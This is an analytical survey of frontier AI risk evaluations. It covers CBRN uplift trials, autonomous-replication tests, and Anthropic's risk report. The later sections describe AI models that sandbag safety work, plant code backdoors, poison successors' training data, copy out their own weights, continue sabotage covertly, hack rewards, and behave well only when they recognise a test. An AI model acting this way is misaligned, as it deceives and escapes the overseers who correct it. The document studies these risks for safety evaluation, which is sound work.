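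In July 2026, researchers from Amazon and its partner Nemesys Insights published one of the largest trials of this kind. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pre-release model would help non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. (A radiological weapon harms people through radiation without a nuclear explosion.) The results informed decisions about the model's release and the protections it needed.

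### The actor, the scope and the baseline

The actor in the threat model has some technical education but no expertise, so Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum for what participants could know. For the chemical scenario, participants needed to have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but couldn't have finished a degree in it. The biological and radiological scenarios had similar limits. The nuclear scenario allowed at most two courses and required none, because introductory courses teach little that would help someone smuggle nuclear material.

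The researchers reasoned that people below the floor couldn't act on the model's instructions, and that people above the ceiling could already plan an attack without it. They also said that including experts would inflate the measured effect, but that seems wrong for a trial with a control group. Experts would write good plans in both groups, so including them would probably shrink the measured effect.

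The ceiling may also exclude some of the people who would gain most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In SecureBio's post *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, the author expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have carried out an attack without AI. Anthropic's example of a CB-1 actor has an undergraduate science degree, and would exceed Amazon's ceiling if the degree were in the relevant subject. A reassuring result from this trial therefore wouldn't show that a model is below CB-1.

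The trial covered attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Participants planned a fixed list of stages, which for most scenarios included obtaining materials, producing the harmful agent, deploying it, and avoiding injury and the police. The researchers chose the agent and the target, and supplied a page about the attacker's life and motives. In three scenarios, the attacker worked alone with $7,500. Fixing these details made the plans easy to compare, but the trial couldn't measure help with choosing a weapon or a target.

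In the nuclear scenario, by contrast, a smuggler with $75,000 had to obtain nuclear material and take it across a border, and the plan ended there. The result therefore applies only to smuggling, not to building or using a bomb.

The baseline group used an ordinary search engine without the model. This comparison measures everything the model adds to the web, including help that other companies' models already give. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial with a narrower comparison, in which novices planned a biological weapons project with either Reflection's model or an existing one, Kimi K3. This trial would not have detected help that both models give. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory.

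Gupta and colleagues set out to measure *material uplift*, a statistically reliable increase, large enough to matter, in what the actor can do compared with public tools.

### Three groups and two kinds of help

The researchers invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered. After checking who was eligible, they ended up with 527 usable "red teams", a term they use for the people playing the attacker. They divided them into three groups for each type of weapon, with a similar mix of experience with language models in each:

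| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Writes a plan with a search engine | Revises it with the model |
| B | Writes a plan with a search engine | Does not take part |
| C | Writes a plan with the model | Does not take part |

*Generative uplift* is the model's help in writing a plan from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B. *Revisionist uplift* is the model's help in improving an existing plan. They measured it by comparing Group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

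The two comparisons can give different results because they involve different skills. A model might be good at noticing that a plan omits a stage but poor at inventing a workable approach, or the reverse. In at least one domain, the comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

The revisionist comparison is flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model. Suppose Group A's average score rises from 4 to 5.2 on the second day. If four more hours with a search engine would have raised it to 4.9, the model contributed only 0.3 of the 1.2 points. The researchers could have separated the model's effect from that of the extra time by bringing Group B back for a second day with the search engine. The generative comparison doesn't have this problem, since everyone in it had six hours.

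### Blind ratings and the decision rule

Two kinds of expert rated the plans. Technical experts had advanced scientific training or experience with the weapons or with nuclear reactors, and operational experts knew about terrorism or organised crime from research, military service or police work. At least two experts of each kind rated every plan, and the researchers brought in another when the ratings differed widely. The experts didn't know who had used the model, and staff removed remarks from the plans that would have revealed this.

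Technical experts scored each stage for accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success. Operational experts estimated the chances that the attacker would manage the non-scientific work and that security forces would stop him. Both groups also estimated the whole plan's chances of delivering the weapon and of causing mass casualties.

They rated each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, which gives the conditional probability that the ransomware example in an earlier section required. Rating stages this way also avoids a fault that Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about a 2024 OpenAI trial. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for any later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who got everything wrong.

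The decision rule counts uplift as material if at least one measure meets both of these conditions:

1. **Statistical significance.** The difference is significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons.
2. **Practical significance.** The gain is at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on the 11-point scale or ten percentage points on an estimated probability.

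Both conditions have to hold for generative and for revisionist uplift.

The researchers used a Bonferroni correction because testing many measures makes false positives more likely. If a model gave no help, 20 independent comparisons would still have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level. The correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would have to be significant at the 0.25% level.

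The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. In the chemical domain, the generative comparison was between 45 plans written with the model and 92 written without it. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of two points and the correction covers 20 comparisons. If the model added one point, which is just enough to be material, the difference would be significant only about 40% of the time. A finding of "no material uplift" therefore doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

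The 10% condition also works badly for unlikely outcomes. Technical experts gave the biological plans written or revised with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. The model can't have added more than 2.6 percentage points to that average, so this measure would not have met the condition even if the plans written without the model had no chance of causing mass casualties. Yet a rise from 0.5% to 2.6% would make a catastrophe about five times as likely. The rule could still detect biological uplift through other measures, such as accuracy, but it would be better to also limit the ratio between the chances of mass casualties with and without the model, since people fear that outcome most.

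### The results

Besides material uplift, the researchers assessed whether the model gave expert-level instruction. Technical experts rated each plan made with the model on a four-point scale, and the domain passed the threshold if at least 10% of the ratings were "expert-level equivalent" or higher.

| Domain | Plans made with the model | Rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
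| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The model passed the threshold for expert-level instruction in all four domains, but it gave material uplift only in the radiological one, where it helped with the technical side of plans written from scratch. In the chemical domain, it improved the operational side of existing plans but not the science.

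Amazon responded by training the model on examples aimed at the problem and updating its content filters. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence that people like the participants would no longer get material help within a few hours. It doesn't show that the model had lost the knowledge, which someone more skilled at getting around safeguards might still extract.

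### How the choice of property changed the verdict

The chemical and radiological results are almost identical on expert-level instruction, at 69% and 68%, but opposite on material uplift. An evaluator who had chosen to measure expert-level instruction would have raised concerns about all four domains, while one who had chosen material uplift would have raised concerns about only one.

The expert-level rating covers only plans made with the model. It measures the model's capability to provide good instructions and involves no comparison with the control group. If good instructions are already online, participants with a search engine can find them too, and the model adds little. Participants may also have failed to use the model's good advice. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a baseline capability that doesn't distinguish one domain from another. The rating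 is a reasonable screening test, since a model that fails it is unlikely to provide much uplift, but a pass only shows that a trial with a control group is worth running.

The paper also uses an even looser criterion, which counts a conversation as scientific instruction if a response contains at least one word from a list of instructional terms, such as "steps", and one from a list of scientific terms, such as "gram", so a cake recipe could qualify. Between 96% and 97.8% of participants with the model had at least one such conversation, which is unsurprising and provides almost no evidence about danger.

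The last criterion, reliability, required the experts' average estimate of the plans' chance of success to be at least as high as the success rate of real plots. Three of 42 known radiological plots led to the use of a weapon, so the threshold for delivery was 7%, and the plans made with the model passed with an average of 23%. 214 of 387 chemical plots did the same, so the threshold was 55%, and the plans failed with an average of 11%. The radiological plans passed partly because so few earlier plots had led to the use of a weapon, and they would have failed against the chemical threshold. This criterion doesn't involve the control group either, so plans written with a search engine might also have passed.

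Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, tested how often ten models complied with harmful requests. The requests succeeded 57.1% of the time overall, with averages ranging from 13% for the most resistant model to 94% for the least. These rates measure the models' safeguards, not what anyone could do with the answers. Kumar and colleagues counted a response as unsafe even if it only repeated harmful content from the request, so a model could score 100% without telling a user anything new.

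### Does the radiological finding meet the paper's own rule?

The rule requires a material gain for both kinds of uplift. The paper's summary of results marks the radiological domain as a pass. But in the written results, the paper reports only significant generative uplift for this domain, and it recommends finding out why the model provided "generative uplift". It doesn't mention a gain from revision in either place.

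The ratings of whole plans add to the doubt. Technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model from the start a 28% chance of delivering the weapon, but revised plans only 17%. Revision could still have produced a material gain on another measure or at a single stage, and operational experts rated revised plans higher, at 28% compared with 21% for new ones. Still, the written account doesn't show that the radiological domain met the full rule.

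Amazon was right to act on the finding anyway, because someone who gets substantial help writing a plan from scratch is dangerous even if the model can't also improve an existing one. Requiring both kinds of uplift also fits poorly with the paper's observation that the two can diverge. A rule that either kind is enough, with a correction for the extra comparisons, would suit the threat model better.

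The paper contains three smaller inconsistencies:

- **The number of experts.** The methods list 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78, but the conclusion says 67. The difference is 11, and there were 11 technical experts each for the radiological and nuclear domains. The paper says these two panels "largely coincided", so the conclusion probably counts the same 11 people once.
- **The 70% threshold.** A note to the results assigns it to reliability, but the methods assign it to scientific instruction. The methods must be right, because no domain scored above 23% on reliability and the radiological one nevertheless passed. An appendix gives scientific instruction the label that the main text uses for reliability, so the note probably survives from an older numbering.
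- **The number of participants.** The group sizes add up to 531, four more than the 527 in the text.

None of these affects the verdict, but the misplaced threshold could lead a reader to think the radiological plans failed a test they passed.

### Earlier trials of attack planning

RAND, an American research institute, made an early attempt to answer the same question with a control group. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three plan a biological attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts scored each plan's viability on a nine-point scale.

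Plans written with a model scored 3.30 on average, and those written without one scored 3.52. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have arisen by chance 64% of the time. No plan in either group was good enough for an attacker to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that language models at the time could not help plan such an attack.

With so few teams, however, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would be a tenth of the scale, which Amazon later counted as material. Walsh pointed out at the time that the same difference in scores could have been significant with more participants. He also thought RAND's conclusion might be overstated, because the teams only wrote plans.

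A team's members mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND added a team of people skilled at getting around refusals, and it received the highest score, 5.24. Its plan was not included in the final scoring discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, but it would probably have ranked near the top anyway. The researchers attributed the team's success mainly to careful reading of academic papers. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or language models scored lowest and third lowest, although both had a model.

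One of the two models also refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. The null result is therefore partly due to the safeguards in place in 2023.

OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students found "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of participants' answers. According to Walsh, critics objected to the correction for multiple comparisons because the result would have been statistically significant without it. The correction is standard practice, but in a test for catastrophic risk, missing a real effect can be much worse than a false alarm, so it would be sensible to report the result with and without the correction.

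*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise threat models and for realistic tests with clear controls. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reached a very different conclusion from the earlier RAND paper. It argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Examples can show that a model has a capability, but they don't measure how much better its users would do than people with a search engine. The two RAND papers therefore don't directly contradict each other, and models had also improved in between.

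### From plans to laboratory work

Nobody can check the experts' estimates by carrying out the plans, but there is some reason to think they are too high. The experts gave the radiological plans made with the model an average 21% chance of causing mass casualties, while none of the 42 real plots caused 100 casualties. If each plot had had a 21% chance of doing so, the probability that none would was about one in 20,000. The comparison isn't exact, since the scenario's goal was to expose 100 people to dangerous radiation, and the participants may have planned better than real plotters. Still, an expert reading a plan can't foresee everything that would go wrong, which could make the estimates too high.

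The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested hands-on work directly and found no clear gain from language models. Among its 153 novices, 5.2% of those with the models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The researchers had switched off the models' safety classifiers, so the classifiers can't explain the lack of a clear gain.

The trial's designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which was lower than the designers intended.

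Hong and colleagues also combined all five laboratory tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this analysis, there is about an 85% chance that language models helped at least a little, and an effect much larger than 2.6 is unlikely. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it is weaker evidence than a result from the comparison they had planned.

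Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for the measurements. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models came to think the models helped them less, while those without access came to believe more strongly that a model would have helped. Participants who used the models more were also no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

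The Amazon and laboratory trials cover different stages of an attack. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so their participants never had to obtain anything or avoid attention. Amazon's participants had to plan for both, but only on paper. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of obtaining what he needs and then a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, or 1% overall. If a model doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by 1.4, his overall chance rises to 2.8% (0.4 × 0.07), a larger increase than either trial alone would have revealed.

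Both results will also become outdated. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025 and warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. The participants had only four hours of training in using models before they began.

### Epoch AI's critique and a reply

Most companies' biological evaluations are much less thorough than these trials. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' published tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found no information about biological evaluations for four of the eight developers.

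The first of Ho and Berg's three main criticisms was that models had reached or passed expert scores on nearly all of the public question sets. A low score on these sets is reassuring, but it is hard to know what a high score means for real attacks.

They also objected that companies publish too little about their other tests. For example, Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 had an internet baseline of 25% and a threshold of five times the baseline for "significant additional risk". Reaching that threshold would take a score of 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%, and Anthropic didn't state the range. Gupta and colleagues list the model's multiplier as 2.53, which would correspond to a score of about 63%. That gain of 38 percentage points would easily meet Amazon's 10% condition on size, although the multiplier is only about half of Anthropic's threshold. The comparison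 shows how much two companies can differ on how large a gain is worrying, but it doesn't show that Opus 4 would have failed Amazon's test, because the two trials used different scoring.

The third criticism is that the tests hardly address the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important, such as manual skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg weren't sure how much these obstacles would hold back an attacker. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating stronger protections for Opus 4, because the evidence made the risk plausible and didn't rule it out. They suggested running laboratory trials regularly, perhaps every six months.

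The SecureBio post responds to this kind of criticism, though it doesn't name Epoch AI. Its author agrees that a good laboratory trial is stronger evidence than a question set, but points out that a trial with enough participants costs millions of dollars. A question set costs tens or hundreds of thousands to develop, and a fraction of that to run on each new model. A company can therefore test every release this way, while researchers might manage a laboratory trial once a year. SecureBio makes such tests, so it has an interest in the argument, but the costs are a real constraint.

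The post also warns that a laboratory trial can miss a danger if it is too short, too difficult or has the wrong participants. People might then read the result as "no risk" when the trial could not have detected the risk. The low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial show how easily this can happen even with careful planning.

SecureBio proposes using occasional trials to find out which cheaper tests predict uplift. In the laboratory trial, for instance, models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Evaluators could turn those mistakes into a question set and give it to each new model. If a model stopped making the mistakes, they would have a specific reason to expect more uplift at that step and to repeat the trial. There is little evidence to use so far, because the author considers only one completed trial, the one by Hong and colleagues, large enough to count.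 A single trial can suggest which questions to include, but evaluators would need several, with models of different ability, to show that better scores go with greater success in the laboratory.

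## Measuring the risk that a model causes harm by its own actions

In the attack-planning trials, the model could only help a person who wanted the attack. To cause harm that nobody wants, a model has to make the attempt itself. This requires the capability to cause the harm, a propensity to do so and an *opportunity*, meaning a situation where its access and tools would let it do damage.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in ten million sessions a year, and one session in 1,000 gives the agent enough access to do serious damage. That makes 10,000 opportunities for harm a year. If the agent attempts harm in one of every 2,000 and succeeds in 40% of its attempts, the company can expect two harmful incidents a year (10,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.4).

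If tests show that the agent would practically never succeed, evaluators can stop there, because it hardly matters how often it tries. If it would succeed 40% of the time, they also need evidence about how many opportunities it will have and its propensity to act on them. The company can estimate the number of opportunities, since it decides what access the agent gets. Propensity is much harder to estimate. To show with 95% confidence that the agent makes an attempt in fewer than one in 2,000 opportunities, evaluators need about 6,000 runs without an attempt, and the agent has to behave in those runs as it would in real use.

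### Autonomous replication

A much-discussed example is autonomous replication, in which a model keeps copies of itself running without human help. In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could do this kind of harmful work from start to finish on its own. The protocol measures only capability, because METR's threat model doesn't require the model to have harmful aims. A thief could steal the model's weights and give it orders.

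METR assembled a range of proxy tasks done on a computer, most of them harmless, and sorted them by how long they take a person. The last two columns below give success rates for two hypothetical models from METR's examples.

| Level | Human time | Example task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Answer a quick research question | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Fix a small bug | 0.97 | 0.7 |
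| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repair a faulty server | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Build a phishing site with a plausible address and login page | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Reproduce a machine-learning paper | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | Find a network flaw and write a worm that hijacks the network's computers | 0 | 0.2 |

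To get a single score, evaluators add up the success rates, which gives a level L, and convert it into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

Model A's rates add up to 4.47, which gives a horizon of 8.2 hours, and Model B's add up to 3.7, which gives 2.8 hours. Model A's horizon is almost three times as long, yet it never completes a task from the top two levels, while Model B completes a fifth of the longest ones. If the path to harm includes a month of skilled work, Model B is more dangerous. METR acknowledged that human working time is not a great measure of dangerous capability, and wanted to develop separate scores for skills such as social engineering and software development.

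METR offered only one threshold, a horizon of one hour, which it called very conservative. It thought that keeping, using or releasing a model below that threshold, or training one with up to four times the effective computing power, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. A model that did everything up to level 2 perfectly and nothing beyond it would be slightly above the threshold, at 1.07 hours. METR had no recommendation it felt able to defend for higher scores. It suggested that a developer whose model crossed a threshold should often pause and build better tests before taking expensive precautions, but warned that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wanted.

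The protocol is also meant to prevent falsely low scores. Evaluators should be willing to spend at least twice as much on computing for the model as a person's labour on the task would cost, have someone read the records of failed runs, and consider whether another team could quickly improve the result. If the 95% confidence interval still includes the threshold, they repeat the tasks or treat the model as over the threshold.

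### Measuring the steps of replication separately

METR re-examined the steps of rogue replication in its *Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench split the threat into capabilities that evaluators can measure separately.

Measuring each step separately helps because evaluators can't tell from a general score where a model would get stuck. Suppose a model has to copy its weights out of the developer's systems, obtain money, rent computers from a company that checks its customers' identity, and keep its copies running. If its chances at these steps are 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4, each given success at the earlier ones, it has a 1.6% chance of completing all four. It is most likely to fail at the identity check, and a high score on long programming tasks would be little evidence that it could pass. If the developer publishes the weights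 or a thief takes them, the model no longer needs the first step, and its chance doubles to 3.2%.

Replication differs from the ransomware example because each new copy can make more copies. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and each makes 0.8 new copies on average before someone shuts it down. The population dies out after about 5,000 copies in total (1,000 / (1 − 0.8)). If each makes 1.2 on average, the tenth generation has about 6,200 copies and the population is still growing. A modest improvement in the model could raise the average from 0.8 to 1.2, but so could a slower response from the companies that rent out computers.

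A test environment contains none of those companies, nor any police or bank staff. In 2024, METR left open the question of how quickly and effectively society would respond to a rogue agent. A mock identity check may be easier than a real one, so a model that passes it might still fail a real check. And since the evaluators told the model to replicate, its success doesn't show whether it would try to do so unasked.

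### Misalignment in high-stakes settings

When models were weaker, developers could argue that a model was unlikely to cause harm largely because its capabilities were low. In a pilot report based mainly on evidence up to August 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that required it to work alone for more than tens of minutes. It also argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning, even when told to, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

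Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about misalignment, and general unreliability is no longer one of them. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. In its threat model, an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation exploits, manipulates or tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions, and so raises the risk of serious harm later. Anthropic lists eight pathways, shown here with invented examples:

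| Pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Broad sandbagging on safety research | The model puts less effort into safety experiments than into other work |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | It alters one result so that a dangerous training method looks safe |
| Code backdoors for future models | It leaves a hidden flaw that a later misaligned model could use |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | It adds examples that teach its successor to conceal mistakes |
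| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | It copies its weights to outside computers and runs there |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | It keeps running on the company's own computers without permission |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | It sabotages the work of a customer that builds AI models |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | It gives officials deliberately skewed advice |

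Self-exfiltration overlaps with replication, but most of the other pathways don't require the model to escape. A model that already does research for the company has the opportunity to cause harm through that work.

Anthropic then defines its terms. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the report claim by claim, welcomes the definitions but disputes some of them. The most important are:

- **Misaligned.** A computation inside the model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's public statement of how Claude should behave. It must also influence the output, or plausibly be able to. Honest mistakes don't count.
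- **Pervasive or context-dependent.** Pervasive misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only in conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss.
- **Known.** Anthropic has reason to think that this kind and degree of misalignment exists.
- **Severe.** It could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

The report divides the covered risk among known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. For each, it multiplies three factors:

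risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity that is true but of doubtful use when nobody can measure the factors. The identity still shows which factor an argument has to address. Anthropic has already observed some misalignment, so it can't argue that known misalignment is improbable and has to argue that the harm is small. For unknown pervasive misalignment, it argues that the probability is very low.

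### What the claims rest on

The eight claims rest on very different evidence. Claims 5 and 6 concern how far Anthropic's protections would limit the harm. The others depend mainly on the following:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capability tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed behaviour, and judgement about how much harm it could do |
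| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Behavioural tests, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, and judgement about training |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, held with less confidence, and judgement that current models couldn't complete a pathway |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Judgement |
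| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgement about how hard it would be and who would want to do it |

*Covert capabilities* are a model's abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight people use to evaluate and correct it. The evidence for Claim 1 is that models are bad at four things: reasoning without writing the steps down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave. Evaluators can measure these skills without knowing whether a model would ever use them.

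Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. It has seen no signs of severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier models, but this is reassuring only if those models couldn't have hidden it. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise tests for those capabilities and do badly on purpose.

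When METR reviewed the 2025 pilot, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low, but thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, a reason that has weakened with each release.

Redwood Research also argues that a misaligned goal may survive training only if the model has strong covert capabilities, because training would otherwise expose and correct the goal. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has such a goal and a 5% chance that it has strong covert capabilities. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.1%. If half of the models with such goals also had the capabilities, it would be 1%.

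Experience with earlier models may also be a poor guide to new ones. The report lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz shares the concern. A model that understands what it would lose by getting caught has a reason to wait until it expects to succeed, so it might first use a strategy well after becoming able to carry it out. The absence of earlier incidents would then partly reflect a lack of good opportunities.

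Claim 4 has the weakest behavioural evidence, because evaluators have to foresee the right conditions to test or find them by luck. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how much the conditions can matter. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model didn't go "rogue" when evaluators gave it a research task. When they instead started it partway through, with a record of earlier reasoning and actions that already led towards sabotage, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, usually covertly.

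The second result doesn't show how often the model would begin sabotage, because the evaluators wrote the beginning. It is more relevant to settings where an agent takes over another agent's unfinished work, and evaluators whose threat model includes such handovers should give it considerable weight.

From this, Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "low". Axios reports that the previous rating was "very low" and that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web adds that Anthropic said its arguments probably still support "very low" but raised the rating because of uncertainty. Mowshowitz objects, correctly, that the total can't be lower than "low" when Claim 8 already gives one part of the risk that rating. He leans towards "medium", but without strict definitions of these terms, evidence can't settle whose rating is more accurate.

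Outsiders have had limited means of checking the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could examine the report's reasoning but not the test records behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

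### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It affects evidence about propensity more than evidence about capability. A model that breaks into a practice network has the skill to do so whether or not it noticed the test, so only a failure is open to doubt. In a propensity test, either result is open to doubt. The model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it has worked out that no real person will be harmed.

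Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. In the others, it behaves as it would in real use and does something harmful 5% of the time. The evaluators see a rate of 1% (0.2 × 5%), a fifth of the rate in real use. They could correct for this if they knew what share of tests the model recognised. But if it recognised 95% of them instead of 80%, the same 1% would imply a rate of 20% in real use.

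Evaluation awareness is hard to measure, and Kumari reports that Anthropic admits its methods for quantifying it are imperfect. The company also warns that a person could tell a model to underperform on dangerous-capability tests.

An experiment in Anthropic's report, which Mowshowitz describes, shows the effect in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to do *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. When they presented a set of coding tasks as a test for reward hacking, the model cheated significantly less often. In many cases it wrote in its reasoning that it was expected not to cheat in the evaluation. The same framing made no significant difference to the version without this training. The experiment shows that a model can have a strong propensity and suppress it when it recognises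 the test, but it doesn't show how common such behaviour is in released models.

Developers reply that they can make tests more realistic, and Anthropic says it is working on this. This works best when evaluators know which details give a test away, such as an invented company with only three employees in its email system. Realistic tests also need to run for longer. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that some behaviour appears only after repeated interactions or under conflicting instructions, which a short test would miss. Even so, a test can't be completely realistic if its designers must make sure nobody gets hurt.

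They also reply that the argument doesn't depend on any single test. Besides its behavioural tests, Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models, experiments with models it deliberately misaligned, and an analysis of how it trained the new ones. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment, while Mowshowitz thinks this awareness could undermine it quite a bit, and considerably more if the model is dangerous. That seems right, because a model with dangerous behaviour to hide has more reason to look for signs of a test.

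Several lines of evidence are much stronger than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose four methods each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all four miss it 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But if one misaligned model in five can evade every method, at least 20% will go undetected. Four behavioural tests that a model can recognise in the same way therefore provide little more evidence than one. An analysis of the training process adds more, because the model's behaviour in a test can't change what its developers rewarded.

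Evaluation awareness also makes the report's distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment less useful. Mowshowitz points out that the narrow context could be any situation where the model is confident it isn't being tested. Such a model would behave well during the evaluation but badly throughout real use. Its misalignment would be context-dependent by Anthropic's definition, but it could cause harm as widespread as pervasive misalignment would.

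### Do these threat models assume a motive?

Sceptics object that such threat models assume motives without evidence. A language model has no obvious reason to corrupt its successor's training data, and a list of sabotage plots can read like fiction. Mowshowitz takes the risks seriously, but he too finds the villainy in many of the pathways "cartoonish". He adds, though, that real villains have often behaved that way.

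The usual reply is that a propensity test only counts behaviour, such as the coding agent reporting failed tests as passed, so it requires no claim about motives. *When is misalignment just a bug* similarly calls a system aligned if it reliably does what the people in charge of it actually intend. It treats much misalignment, though not strategic deception, as similar to ordinary software bugs.

Harmful behaviour can also have causes other than malice. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards models for solving problems aggressively, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. It also says METR found agents routinely trying to cheat on its hardest tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's break-ins by the company's models partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit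 of a narrow task.

This reply is a stronger argument for the tests than for the whole threat model. Anthropic's threat model concerns deliberate harm, and the company's *Risk Report* of February 2026 still called it "Sabotage". Some pathways require very little motive. A model that fakes the result of a safety experiment to finish its task corrupts the research as effectively as a saboteur would. But a model would have reason to plant a backdoor for a future model only if it had an aim beyond its current task. For pathways like that, the sceptics are right that there is little direct evidence of the propensity, and Anthropic itself argues that severe misalignment of this kind is unlikely. Evaluators can still tell a model to plant a backdoor in a test system and see whether reviewers notice, which requires no assumption about the model's aims.

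## Finding out that a threat model is wrong or incomplete

Tests built from a threat model can't reveal a harm that the threat model omits. If evaluators list eight ways for a model to cause harm and the model fails at all eight, they have learned nothing about a ninth. Barnett and Thiergart made complete threat modelling their first assumption for this reason, and no procedure can prove that assumption true. To show that nothing is missing from a list, evaluators would have to compare it with a list they already knew was complete.

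More testing doesn't solve the problem. Automated attackers now find more vulnerabilities than human testers on standard safety benchmarks, at lower cost. Some people conclude that human testers are becoming dispensable, but Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, replies that this comparison covers only the search through a fixed set of harms that the benchmark's creators chose in advance. Adding harms to that set is a separate activity, which faster searching doesn't help with.

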